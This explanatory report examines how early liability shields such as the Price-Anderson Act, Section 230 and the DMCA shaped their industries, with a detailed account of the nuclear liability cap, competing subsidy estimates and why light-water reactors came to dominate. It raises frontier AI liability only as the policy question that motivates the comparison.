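# Early Liability Shields for New Technologies and Their Effect on Industry Structure

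## What is a liability shield, and what can it lock in?

A liability shield is a rule that removes or limits a party's legal duty to pay for harm. Legislatures have sometimes given one to a young industry before anyone knew what the industry would become. The US Congress shielded nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and online services in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, then limited online services' copyright liability in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The European Union gave internet companies a similar shield in its e-commerce directive of 2000. The core of all four is still law. They often come up as precedents now that legislators have to decide what frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) should owe when their systems cause harm.

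The claim that a liability shield stays in place once a legislature grants it needs different evidence from the claim that it shapes the industry by helping some firms and technologies to win. People tend to conflate the two, but a statute can last seventy years and make little difference to the industry it covers, or have all its effect in the first five years.

### Tort law

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to people or property. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates a patient's right leg instead of the left. CALI's textbook chapter *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* explains that tort suits are civil actions between private parties, so the patient brings the case rather than a prosecutor. The patient's lawyer may well take about a third of the award.

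The usual standard is negligence, meaning liability for failing to take reasonable care. Everyone owes this care to anyone their activity foreseeably puts at risk, even without a contract (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). In the United States, judges made most of this law, and it varies by state. The injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the injury would not have happened without that failure. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts are warier of claims for lost revenue alone than of claims for injury or property damage.

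Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area, and, in varying degrees, to defective products.

Tort law compensates the injured and deters carelessness. *The EARN IT Act Raises Good Questions About End-to-End Encryption*, by the lawyer Stewart Baker (2020), illustrates deterrence with a carmaker whose gas tanks explode in rear-end collisions. The carmaker gains from the risky tank because it makes the car cheaper or more popular. Liability makes the carmaker pay the burned drivers, so it bears the design's costs as well as getting its benefits. *Removing Torts* (Grey, 2025) adds that lawsuits expose bad conduct that might otherwise stay hidden.

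### Forms of shield

Shields come in several forms, and a single law can combine them.

- Immunity bars a kind of claim whatever the defendant knew or did. Section 230 belongs here.
- A safe harbour holds only while the defendant meets stated conditions. The DMCA and the e-commerce directive protect companies that host other people's material in this way.
- A liability cap sets the most that a party must pay for one event.
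- An indemnity is a promise by one party, such as a government, to pay what another owes.
- Channelling places all legal or financial responsibility for an accident on one party, usually the operator, so that its suppliers bear none. The Price-Anderson Act combines channelling with a cap and an indemnity.

A firm that fails the conditions of a safe harbour is judged under ordinary law, and may still not be liable. Baker discusses a draft US bill of 2020 that would have let victims sue online services for recklessly distributing child sexual abuse images, with a safe harbour for companies that certified they followed a set of best practices. A company that ignored the best practices could still have argued to a jury that it had not been reckless. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the drawback of a safe harbour is that it gives a company little reason to do more than the conditions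 require.

Shields also differ in how long they last and what remedy they leave injured people. Grey contrasts the temporary measures of the COVID-19 pandemic with the US shield for gun manufacturers, which has no end date. Workers' compensation protects employers from lawsuits but pays injured workers through a separate scheme. Most of the shields in Grey's survey don't replace lawsuits with another remedy.

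### Arguments for and against shielding a young industry

The economic case for a shield is that the makers of a new technology collect only part of the benefit it creates, but full liability would make them pay for all of the harm. They would then forgo some activities that do more good than harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues think strict liability is more likely to have this effect than negligence. Insurance may not solve this problem, because insurers price risk from past claims and a new technology has none.

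A small company can also go bankrupt defending a lawsuit before the courts settle the rule, even if the rule would have favoured it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that wider liability for online platforms would entrench the largest ones, because small and new companies could not afford the legal and compliance costs. Even Baker, who wants Section 230 narrowed, accepts that the online service AOL could not have afforded tens of thousands of people to police its chatrooms in 1996.

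By contrast, *What Should We Do About Section 230?* (Baker, 2020) says that "Immunity from tort liability is a subsidy". Baker writes that governments often give it to nascent industries, but as an industry grows, so does the harm it can do, and the immunity "has to be justified anew". This subsidy is unusual because no legislature votes money for it, so nobody has to state its cost, which falls on injured people who cannot recover their losses. It also favours the shielded industry over others that still face ordinary lawsuits.

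The other drawback is that shielded companies take less care. Franks (2024), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, said of online platforms that "Doing nothing is always cheaper than helping", and that unqualified immunity rewards recklessness. Grey argues that legislatures should start from a presumption against immunity. Before granting it, they would have to identify the public interest at stake, estimate how likely lawsuits are to succeed, and work out what victims would lose and how much deterrence would weaken. They would then make any shield as narrow as possible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and defends durable, general rules, including ordinary tort redress, that apply to everyone whether politically favoured or not, a view that makes special shields as suspect as special burdens.

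Not everyone accepts the word "subsidy". Duffield (2021) calls Section 230 "Far from a handout" and treats it as restating the constitutional guarantee of free speech. The disagreement is about what courts would have done without the statute, because a shield transfers money only if the defendant would otherwise have had to pay. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, thinks free-speech principles would probably have led US courts to a similar rule anyway. If so, the value of Section 230 came more from sparing defendants years of uncertainty than from sparing them damages. This argument does not apply to nuclear power, because free-speech principles do not excuse reactor accidents. *Want to Kill Facebook and Google* (2019) defends Section 230 while calling it a "financial subsidy", so accepting the label does not imply opposing the law.

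### What a cap removes and what insolvency removes

An estimate of how much deterrence a liability shield removes must start with how much existed before the shield, which may have been little for very large accidents. A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as a liability of $30,000.

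In a hypothetical case, a firm is strictly liable, has no insurance, and runs an activity with a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $20 billion of harm. The expected cost of that harm is $20 million a year.

| Firm | Most it can pay | Expected cost to the firm per year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion in assets, no cap | $2 billion | $2 million |
| $2 billion in assets, $500 million cap | $500 million | $0.5 million |
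| $50 billion in assets, no cap | $20 billion | $20 million |
| $50 billion in assets, $500 million cap | $500 million | $0.5 million |

For the smaller firm, insolvency removes $18 million of the $20 million, and the cap removes only another $1.5 million. For the larger firm, the cap causes the entire reduction. Whether a cap matters much therefore depends on how rich the protected firms are.

Now suppose that a safety measure would halve the chance of the accident. It would save society $10 million a year in expected harm, so it is worth buying at any price below that. The measure is worth $1 million to the smaller firm, or $250,000 with the cap. In Shavell's notation, care costs *x* and reduces the probability of an accident to *p(x)*. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p(x)L*, where *L* is the harm. If a strictly liable, risk-neutral firm has assets *y* smaller than *L*,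 it minimises *x* + *p(x)y* instead. A cap below *y* replaces *y* in that formula.

The problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. Suppose the safety measure costs $1.5 million a year and a court would regard it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the smaller, uncapped firm doesn't buy it, because it would save only $1 million. Under negligence, the firm buys it because it eliminates the firm's entire expected liability of $2 million.

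Potentially insolvent firms do not always take too little care. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2006), in *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution?*, point out that a court can no longer take money a firm has already spent on precaution, which makes precaution cheaper for such a firm than for a solvent one. Its choice of precautions may still be skewed, because a firm with $2 billion gains nothing by turning a $20 billion accident into a $10 billion one when either would wipe it out.

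Compulsory insurance is one remedy. Firms with little to lose have a weak motive to insure voluntarily. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would go towards losses the firm would never have borne. Requiring insurance makes the firm pay the whole expected cost through its premium. This improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. Otherwise, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care. Direct safety regulation avoids that problem, but regulators have to know which precautions to require.

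### How early choices persist

Economists call a process path dependent when its outcome depends on past events as well as present conditions. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the width of the track. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the first modern railways. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, although most engineers have favoured a broader gauge. New lines copied the gauge of the lines they joined so that trains could run through. This is a case of increasing returns, in which a technique becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people use it. Techniques are even more likely to persist when the parts of a system have to fit together and when investments are hard to undo.

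A model by the economist W. Brian Arthur shows how a worse technique can win when payoffs rise with the number of users. The first adopter would get 10 from technique A and 4 from technique B, so they choose A, and so does everyone after. Once ninety people have adopted A, it pays 19. B would have paid 31 with as many users, but it has none and still pays 4, so nobody switches. Lock-in means that an early choice persists because reversing it has become costly, even if people would now prefer another.

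The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that somebody usually has a reason to prevent such an outcome. The owner of B could sell below cost at first and recover the money later. If that is not worthwhile, perhaps switching is not worth its cost. Puffert answers that early adopters and suppliers often cannot foresee the payoffs. The objection is weaker still for statutes, because nobody owns a better liability rule or can sell it at a loss until it catches on.

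In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described a related problem for governments. In a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wrote that early in a technology's life "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and that by the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". He advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. He thought this was hardest for technologies that need long lead times, large units, heavy capital and specialised infrastructure, and nuclear power was one of his cases. If a government postpones a special liability rule, ordinary tort law applies in the meantime.

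### Three things a shield may lock in

A shield may lock in the legal rule itself, because companies plan around the rule and replacing it creates a period in which nobody is sure what the law requires. The Mercatus Center gives this disruption as a reason not to rewrite Section 230 from top to bottom. Governments can make a rule even harder to change by including it in trade agreements. Baker complained that the United States had made Section 230 a "low-rent constitutional amendment" by writing its substance into the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. He also predicted in February 2020 that the law was unlikely to go another five years without substantial amendment, but it did.

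A shield may also lock in the leading firms, though it is disputed whether it protects them or helps their challengers more. *Want to Kill Facebook and Google* concedes that today's internet giants owe their dominance partly to Section 230, but argues that they would be more secure without it because challengers need the protection more. Settling the dispute requires comparing evidence on which firms entered and left the market with an estimate of what would have happened under another rule. The statute's survival alone can't settle it.

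Finally, a shield may lock in a technical or business design. A start-up that receives thousands or millions of comments cannot check each one the way a newspaper can check the five or six letters it prints each day. *CDA 230 Then and Now* (2018) says that Yelp's reviews and Wikipedia's user-edited articles arguably exist only because of the immunity. It also points out that the rule favours other people's commentary over that of a company or its employees. This gives any firm a legal reason to host strangers' writing rather than hire writers.

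These three do not always occur together. AOL was the obvious beneficiary when Congress passed Section 230, and Google did not start until 1998, so the rule stayed while the leading firms changed. A firm's success under a shield also does not show how much the shield contributed to it. In *Untangling Tech Merit and Tech Privilege*, Mitchell asks how anyone could now separate what the web companies earned from what "was given" to them, and doubts that experience can answer the question, since nobody has seen the same industry develop without the help.

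## How does the Price-Anderson Act limit nuclear liability?

The Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of large US power reactors to provide a set sum for accident victims and caps the industry's total liability at that amount. The cap was about $16 billion in 2025. A small part comes from insurance and the rest from a pool that every owner pays into after an accident. The 1957 version had a much lower cap, and the federal government promised to pay most of it.

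### What the industry told Congress

Until 1954 the federal government owned all US reactors and acted as its own insurer. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but it made the companies responsible for any harm and released the government from liability. Francis McCune of General Electric had already told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that this would be a problem. *Controlling the Atom*, an official history by Mazuzan and J. Samuel Walker, quotes his warning that it was "entirely possible for damage to exceed the corporate assets" of any contractor or insurer. McCune wanted private insurance to cover as much as it could and the government to cover losses above that.

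The AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. In 1955 they reported that a catastrophe was unlikely but could be worse than anything known in industry. No company could take on such a risk alone, so by May 1956 the insurers had organised three pools, which together offered $60 million to $65 million per plant. They had never offered another industry more than $15 million.

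Utilities and suppliers at first held different positions on liability insurance. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of the New York utility Consolidated Edison, said the lack of insurance would not delay its reactor. In January 1956, an expert panel advised the Joint Committee that the problem would not delay anyone for two or three years, and that federal insurance should be a last resort. By March 1956 two liability bills were before Congress and the companies had hardened their position. Searing now said Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but not put fuel in it until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they would not even start construction. Time magazine reported that companies had committed more than $150 million to five nuclear plants but were building none of them, and it named liability insurance as the big obstacle.

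These companies stood to gain from a liability limit, so their threats warrant some caution. Representative Chet Holifield complained in 1955 that firms which had campaigned to enter the field were "suddenly becoming a little coy".

### The first ceiling

The AEC's staff drafted a bill with no ceiling on the federal indemnity. They argued that any figure would be arbitrary and might not fully compensate victims. Senator Clinton Anderson, a former insurance executive who chaired the Joint Committee, doubted that Congress would pass what he called "a blank check". The committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested a ceiling of $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. According to Mazuzan, Ramey had no hard evidence about what a realistic figure would be.

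The Act, which became law in September 1957, capped nuclear liability at $560 million. A reactor's operator had to buy $60 million of private insurance, the most available, and the government promised to cover the next $500 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), estimates that the cap equals about $5 billion in 2019 dollars.

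Congress set a ten-year term for the Act, but when a term ends, only the power to cover newly licensed reactors expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that reactors already covered keep their liability protection for as long as they operate.

### How the federal share disappeared

In 1965, Congress extended the Act to 1977. It left the liability ceiling unchanged but provided that the government's share would fall by any amount insurers offered above $60 million. A 1966 amendment removed the need to prove fault after a serious release of radiation.

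The 1975 renewal, which extended the act to 1987, began replacing federal indemnity with retrospective premiums, which members of an insurance pool owe only after an accident. Each owner of a large reactor had to promise up to $5 million per reactor if an accident anywhere in the country did more damage than private insurance covered. Each new large reactor therefore added $5 million to the pool and reduced the government's exposure by the same amount. Federal indemnity for large operating reactors ended in November 1982, when the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, licensed the 80th large reactor. The pool then stood at $400 million and private insurance at $160 million, for a total of $560 million.

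The table shows who would have paid for an accident whose damages reached the liability ceiling. The 1978 figures come from Chief Justice Burger's Supreme Court opinion, the 2025 figures from the Congressional Research Service, and the others from Arceneaux and colleagues.

| Year | Private insurance | Reactor owners' pool | Federal government | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | none | $500 million | $560 million |
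| 1978 | $140 million | $315 million | $105 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $400 million | none | $560 million |
| 1988 | $200 million | $7.14 billion | none | $7.34 billion |
| 2025 | $500 million | $15.0 billion | none | $15.5 billion |

By 1982, inflation had reduced the real value of the $560 million ceiling by some 70%, to about $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars. The commitment was therefore much smaller in real terms when the industry took over the government's share.

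In 1988, Congress renewed the Act to 2002 and raised the maximum retrospective premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, with later adjustments for inflation. It also added a 5% surcharge for accidents that exhaust the fund, and gave federal courts jurisdiction over the lawsuits because the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led to more than 150 cases in various courts.

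A stopgap law of February 2003 extended the Act only to 2004, so the power to cover new reactors had lapsed by the time Congress renewed the Act in August 2005. The renewal ran to 2025 and raised the maximum premium to $95.8 million. It also let a plant made up of several small reactors count as one reactor in the pool if each reactor has a capacity of 100 to 300 megawatts and the plant's total capacity is no more than 1,300 megawatts.

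The latest renewal is by far the longest, extending the Act by forty years to the end of 2065. The draft report that the NRC's chairman approved in October 2021 had recommended a ten-year extension, so that Congress could look again at new reactor designs and plant closures. Congress included the forty-year extension in a spending law, the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024. Some accounts wrongly credit the ADVANCE Act, a nuclear licensing law from July 2024.

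### Who pays now

The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each site. The only seller of this cover is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurance companies that grew out of the pools of 1956. Pooling suits a risk with few customers and very large possible losses, because each insurer takes only a small share of the risk at every plant. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for a single-reactor site was about $1.1 million in 2025.

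This layer has not kept up with inflation. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the maximum available was $60 million in 1960, worth $518 million in 2019 dollars, and $450 million from 2017, worth $469 million. The executives who studied the problem in 1955 had expected insurers to offer more as they learned about the hazard, but in real terms almost all the growth in coverage has come from the reactor owners.

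The owners' pool is the second layer. If damage exceeds $500 million, the owners split the excess equally across 95 reactors, including a closed one at San Onofre in California, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers together provide $15.5 billion. The 5% surcharge adds about $7.9 million per reactor and raises the total to $16.3 billion.

If an accident does $3 billion of damage to the public, the insurers pay $500 million and reactor owners pay the remaining $2.5 billion, or about $26 million for each reactor in the pool. The owner of the damaged reactor pays the same share as every other owner. No owner pays more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so the last of the money arrives in the second year. After an accident that used up the whole pool, payments would run into a seventh year, at no more than about $2.3 billion a year. The annual limit protects owners' finances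 but may delay payments to victims.

### How a claim works

The Act channels the cost of an accident to the reactor's operator. A supplier can still be liable under US law, but the operator's coverage pays on behalf of anyone who is. At Three Mile Island, that coverage protected the owners and the firms that had designed, maintained or sold equipment for the plant. An injured person can claim from the operator without working out which company was at fault. Few would have another source of compensation, because ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

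The operator also loses most of its legal defences if the NRC decides that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release of radiation beyond the site that has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. Claimants then need to prove only their injury or loss, its amount, and that the release caused it. This is close to strict liability, which most states now apply to nuclear accidents anyway, so the rule matters less than it did in 1966.

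Without such a finding, a claimant may have to show that the operator fell below a standard of care. Most federal courts have followed an appeals court ruling in the Three Mile Island litigation that based this standard on federal limits on radiation doses. Arceneaux and colleagues note that this makes the law more uniform but gives claimants more to prove. The Act also bars punitive damages, though district courts disagree about whether the ban applies when no government money is at stake.

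The difficulty of proving causation also limits what the industry pays, and for illnesses that develop slowly it may limit payments more than the cap does. A cancer that appears twenty years after a release looks like any other cancer, and most states require the patient to show that radiation more likely than not caused it. A presidential commission concluded in 1990 that this rule would defeat many deserving claims, and it proposed partial payment where the evidence was weaker. Congress held hearings but took no further action.

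### Above the ceiling

If a court finds that claims may exceed the liability limit, payments beyond 15% of that limit need its approval. The court can approve them only if they follow a plan for distributing the money, or if it finds that paying early would not prejudice such a plan. The plan must set aside money for illnesses that have not yet appeared. The president must send Congress an estimate of the damage, proposals for finding more money, and a compensation plan.

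Congress promised in 1975 to "take whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate" after such a disaster, and in 1988 it stated the aim as "full and prompt compensation". Neither promise is an indemnity, since the Act does not identify a source for the extra money and a future Congress would have to vote for it.

The promise did matter in court. In 1973 two organisations and 40 people who lived near Duke Power's planned reactors in North and South Carolina sued to have the Act declared unconstitutional. A district court agreed, holding that the $560 million limit bore no rational relation to the possible losses, encouraged carelessness, and gave victims nothing in return for the rights they lost.

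The Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Burger conceded that any ceiling would be arbitrary in a sense, but held that Congress could reasonably use one to bring private firms into nuclear power. He noted that the licensing rules still applied in full and that a utility that wrecked its own reactor would suffer heavily even with a cap. He also found that an assured fund and the commitment from Congress gave victims a fair substitute for suing a company that might soon run out of money.

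The residents could bring the case only if they showed that the Act was responsible for the plants. The district court found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke Power could not have completed and run the plants without it, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The finding rested largely on what company officials had told Congress in 1956–57 and 1975, so it is not independent evidence that the shield built the industry. Three justices agreed with the result but thought the Court should not have decided whether the Act was constitutional.

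### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 is the largest test of the system so far. Insurers had money ready for living expenses by the time Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. The last litigation ended in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million in all, of which $42 million was compensation and $29 million was expenses. The total was well within the first layer of coverage, which rose from $140 million to $160 million in 1979.

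Cleaning up the reactor itself cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times as much, and none of that counted as damage to the public. This expense supports Burger's point that an operator has a lot to lose even when a cap limits what it owes its neighbours.

No US accident has gone beyond the first layer, so the owners have never had to pay into the pool. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, did far more damage. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues give total damages above $200 billion. The US limit for one incident is less than a fifth of the lower figure. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a US accident like Fukushima would be $47.8 billion, about half of the lower figure, because the owners would owe a full set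 of premiums for each of the three reactors.

Some estimates for American plants also exceed the ceiling. Arceneaux and colleagues collected figures from operators' licence renewal applications for the worst accident each had modelled. The economic cost outside the site ranged from $6 billion to $57 billion, and the fund held $13.4 billion at the time. The NRC considers accidents of this size very unlikely.

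### Is the fund large enough?

Supporters of the Act say that it gives victims a secure source of money, probably sooner than ordinary lawsuits would, and that it has cost taxpayers little. This argument is persuasive for most accidents. A utility alone could be unable to pay further claims after a few billion dollars of damage, while the pool also draws on the assets of every other reactor owner. Victims might do worse under the Act only if the damage and the operator's worth both exceeded the fund, because the cap would then protect the operator's shareholders.

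Critics reply that the worst accidents are the ones that matter, and that limiting liability for them is a subsidy. Fukushima supports their argument, because after an accident on that scale most of the compensation would depend on a vote in Congress, and the industry would not have paid in advance for the limit on its liability.

Raising the ceiling on payments would strain the reactor owners in the pool. An analysis of company accounts by Arceneaux and colleagues found that owners could afford to pay between $20 million and $50 million a year per reactor. Smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay more than that. The current maximum of $24.7 million is near the bottom of this range, so there may be some room to increase it. The fund shrinks whenever a reactor leaves the pool. The United States had 110 operating reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020. The Congressional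 Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) counts 94 licensed reactors and reports that owners plan to restart three that had closed.

### Where the government still pays

The Department of Energy indemnifies the contractors that run its nuclear facilities for their whole liability, up to $16.6 billion per incident. Power reactors below 100 megawatts also keep a version of the 1957 arrangement. When Congress created the owners' pool in 1975, it included only reactors that had to carry the maximum available insurance, which meant those of 100 megawatts or more. As the pool grew, it replaced federal indemnity for large reactors, but small reactors kept theirs because they never joined.

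A small power reactor must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million in insurance, depending on its capacity and how many people live nearby. The government covers damage above that amount, up to a total of $560 million, a limit that has not changed since 1957, even for inflation.

The 100-megawatt threshold can put similar plants under very different rules. NuScale Power has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. A single $74 million policy would cover all six, the government would be responsible for the next $486 million, and the owner would owe nothing to the pool. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors would need $500 million of insurance and could owe the pool up to $165.9 million after an accident elsewhere.

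For decades the size threshold hardly mattered, because every commercial reactor in the country was above it. But some new designs fall below it, including X-energy's 80-megawatt reactor for a site in Texas. The NRC has been studying whether to require more insurance for reactors of this size.

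## Did the nuclear shield shape the reactor industry?

The Price-Anderson Act had been law for six years before a US utility ordered a full-scale reactor without federal money. Jersey Central Power and Light ordered it in 1963 for the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey. Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *Innovation Pathway Study*, a report for the US Department of Energy, calculate that utilities ordered another 222 gigawatts of nuclear capacity over the next twelve years. Between 1975 and 2000, utilities ordered only nine plants and cancelled all of them.

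### Few sellers and many buyers

Fourteen companies tried to enter the power reactor business, but only four sold commercial reactors: General Electric (GE), Westinghouse, Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering. GE and Westinghouse reactors still made up about 80% of US nuclear capacity in 2016. Sixty-one utilities bought reactors, including 31 that bought one and 13 that bought two. Only seven utilities managed the construction themselves. About 45 had ordered or built a plant before Oyster Creek started running in late 1969, so most bought without seeing how a commercial plant performed.

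A liability shield could produce this pattern. Reactor makers did not have to fear losing their other businesses because of an accident, and a utility could own a plant capable of doing more damage than the whole company was worth. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that the shield was essential, and their main evidence is that the makers told Congress so in 1956–57. Charles Weaver, a vice president of Westinghouse, testified that "we cannot risk the financial stability of our company" for such a small project.

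Weaver had a motive to say this, just as the utilities had a motive to threaten not to build. But the worry is plausible, because Westinghouse and GE had large businesses outside nuclear power to lose. Without a shield, the only willing sellers might have been companies with few assets.

This argument is about whether the industry would have started at all. It does not explain which reactor makers won, because the Act offered all of them the same protection. The protection, though still in force, was also not enough to keep orders coming when real construction costs rose by 440% between plants begun in 1966–67 and those begun in 1974–75, and growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to about 3%.

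State price regulation also protected small utilities, because regulators usually let them recover the cost of a new plant from customers. MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, calls the Price-Anderson Act "instrumental" but also describes price regulation as "a de facto insurance policy" for utilities that tried an experimental technology.

### What the cap was worth

If the cap saved owners enough money, it could have led utilities to choose nuclear power over coal. Estimates of the saving differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

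Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used insurance prices to estimate what the liability cap was worth to reactor owners. They took the premium for the first $160 million of cover as a measure of how much insurers expect to pay out. They combined this with the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident and fitted a curve that gives the probability of a loss of any size. The cap's value comes from the losses above it, which owners do not have to insure. By this method, the cap was worth $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and $22 million after the 1988 amendments raised it.

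The economists Heyes and Liston-Heyes argue in *Capping Environmental Liability* that Dubin and Rothwell misread the insurance policy in this calculation. If an accident does $1 billion of damage, the insurers pay the first $160 million. Dubin and Rothwell had them paying nothing, as if the policy covered only accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. Under that assumption, smaller accidents must be more frequent to justify the same premium, so the fitted curve overstates the losses above the cap. With this corrected, the subsidy falls to $13.3 million per reactor per year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after them.

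The corrected method is still unreliable. Heyes and Liston-Heyes also applied it to a reactor in Ontario, where Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. With a one-in-a-million annual chance of the worst accident, the estimated subsidy was C$0.67 million a year if that accident did $1 billion of damage and C$164 million if it did $100 billion. Making a $10 billion accident ten times as likely raised the estimate only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. An expected loss should rise much more than that, so the curve-fitting seems to determine much of the estimate.

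Heyes later wrote in Regulation (2002), a policy magazine, that both sets of US estimates were "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The estimates depend on insurers knowing the true odds of a catastrophe and pricing their policies accordingly, and Heyes thinks no insurer knows those odds.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) estimates the subsidy from the liability cap using safety studies instead of insurance premiums. The office took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and estimates of injuries and property damage from a model of a radioactive release near Philadelphia. It counted $5 million of liability for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. The resulting subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor per year. Even ten times that amount would have been only about 1% of the cost of electricity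 from a new plant. New nuclear power cost about 30% more than coal or gas in the same analysis, so the cap would rarely have changed which type of plant a utility built in 2008. But the cap was then about $10 billion, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the much lower cap of the 1960s.

For that earlier period, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated in 1975 what extra insurance would cost. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, the estimate was between $317,000 and $403,000 per reactor per year in 2001 dollars. NIRS also cites an Energy Information Administration estimate of $3.05 billion a year for the whole industry in 1991 dollars, or roughly $28 million per reactor.

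The table gives the subsidy per reactor per year. The amounts are in dollars of different years, but inflation explains little of the spread.

| Estimate | Method | With a $560 million cap | After the 1988 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office | Price of extra insurance | $0.3–0.4 million | no estimate |
| Dubin and Rothwell | Premiums and a worst-case probability | $60 million | $22 million |
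| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | The same, with the policy terms corrected | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |
| Congressional Budget Office | Safety studies | no estimate | $0.6 million |

Gillespie and colleagues converted the two academic estimates to 2010 dollars. Dubin and Rothwell's estimate becomes $122 million before the amendments and $45 million after, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes's becomes $26 million and $4.7 million. Even with the lower pair of estimates, the subsidy totals about $14 billion by 2005, slightly more than the $12.7 billion the AEC spent on civilian power reactor research from 1954 to 1972. But that total depends on the figures Heyes called unreliable, and under the General Accounting Office's estimate, the subsidy would be a small fraction of the research budget.

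The estimates also depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the Act. The academic studies assume that owners would have bought insurance against the full loss, but nobody was selling it. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, summarises a 2002 article in which Rothwell instead reasoned that owners could not have paid for damage beyond their insurance and assets, and concluded that the Act had therefore given the industry no direct subsidy.

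None of these figures reflects Weaver's concern. An average cost of a few hundred thousand dollars a year is trivial for Westinghouse, but a board may still refuse to accept a tiny chance of losing the company, especially if it cannot buy enough insurance at any price. The cap could therefore have been decisive in 1957 even if it was worth little on average.

### Why light water won

All US commercial reactors now operating use ordinary water, called light water, to cool the core. In Westinghouse's design, high pressure keeps the water from boiling, while in GE's the water boils and the steam drives the turbine directly. In the 1950s engineers were also working on reactors cooled by gas, liquid sodium or organic fluids, and on reactors that used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

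The best-known explanation for the dominance of light water reactors comes from Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990). Cowan considers light water inferior to some of its rivals and argues that it won because the US Navy developed it first, for submarines. Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, chose it before other studies were complete. The first civilian plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, also used light water, although the AEC had wanted more research before building it. By the end of 1960 the Navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction, and GE and Westinghouse had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

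This head start mattered because reactor builders learn from each plant. Cowan cites the economist Martin Zimmerman's estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. The design with the most users improved fastest and became harder to displace, as in Arthur's model of competing techniques.

Early cost forecasts showed no clear winner. In a 1954 survey that Cowan cites, the boiling-water design had the lowest estimate, at 0.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, just ahead of a fast breeder (which makes new fuel as it runs) at 0.65 cents and pressurised water at 0.68 cents. The most expensive design, cooled by sodium, came to 1.03 cents, and the survey's author thought even that gap might be within the margin of error.

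Gillespie and colleagues are less convinced that the better technologies lost. They report that light-water reactors were the most economical and reliable in the AEC's own experiments and demonstration plants. The AEC gave up on a sodium-cooled plant at Hallam, Nebraska, in 1964 after equipment failures, and the core of the Fermi breeder reactor in Michigan melted down in 1966. Heavy-water projects also ran late. In Cowan's comparison of operating records up to 1987, heavy-water reactors still came out ahead, and light water's rivals might have done better with as much early investment as the Navy gave it. But the AEC had narrowed the choice before commercial competition began, by concentrating mostly on improving light water after its second round of demonstration plants.

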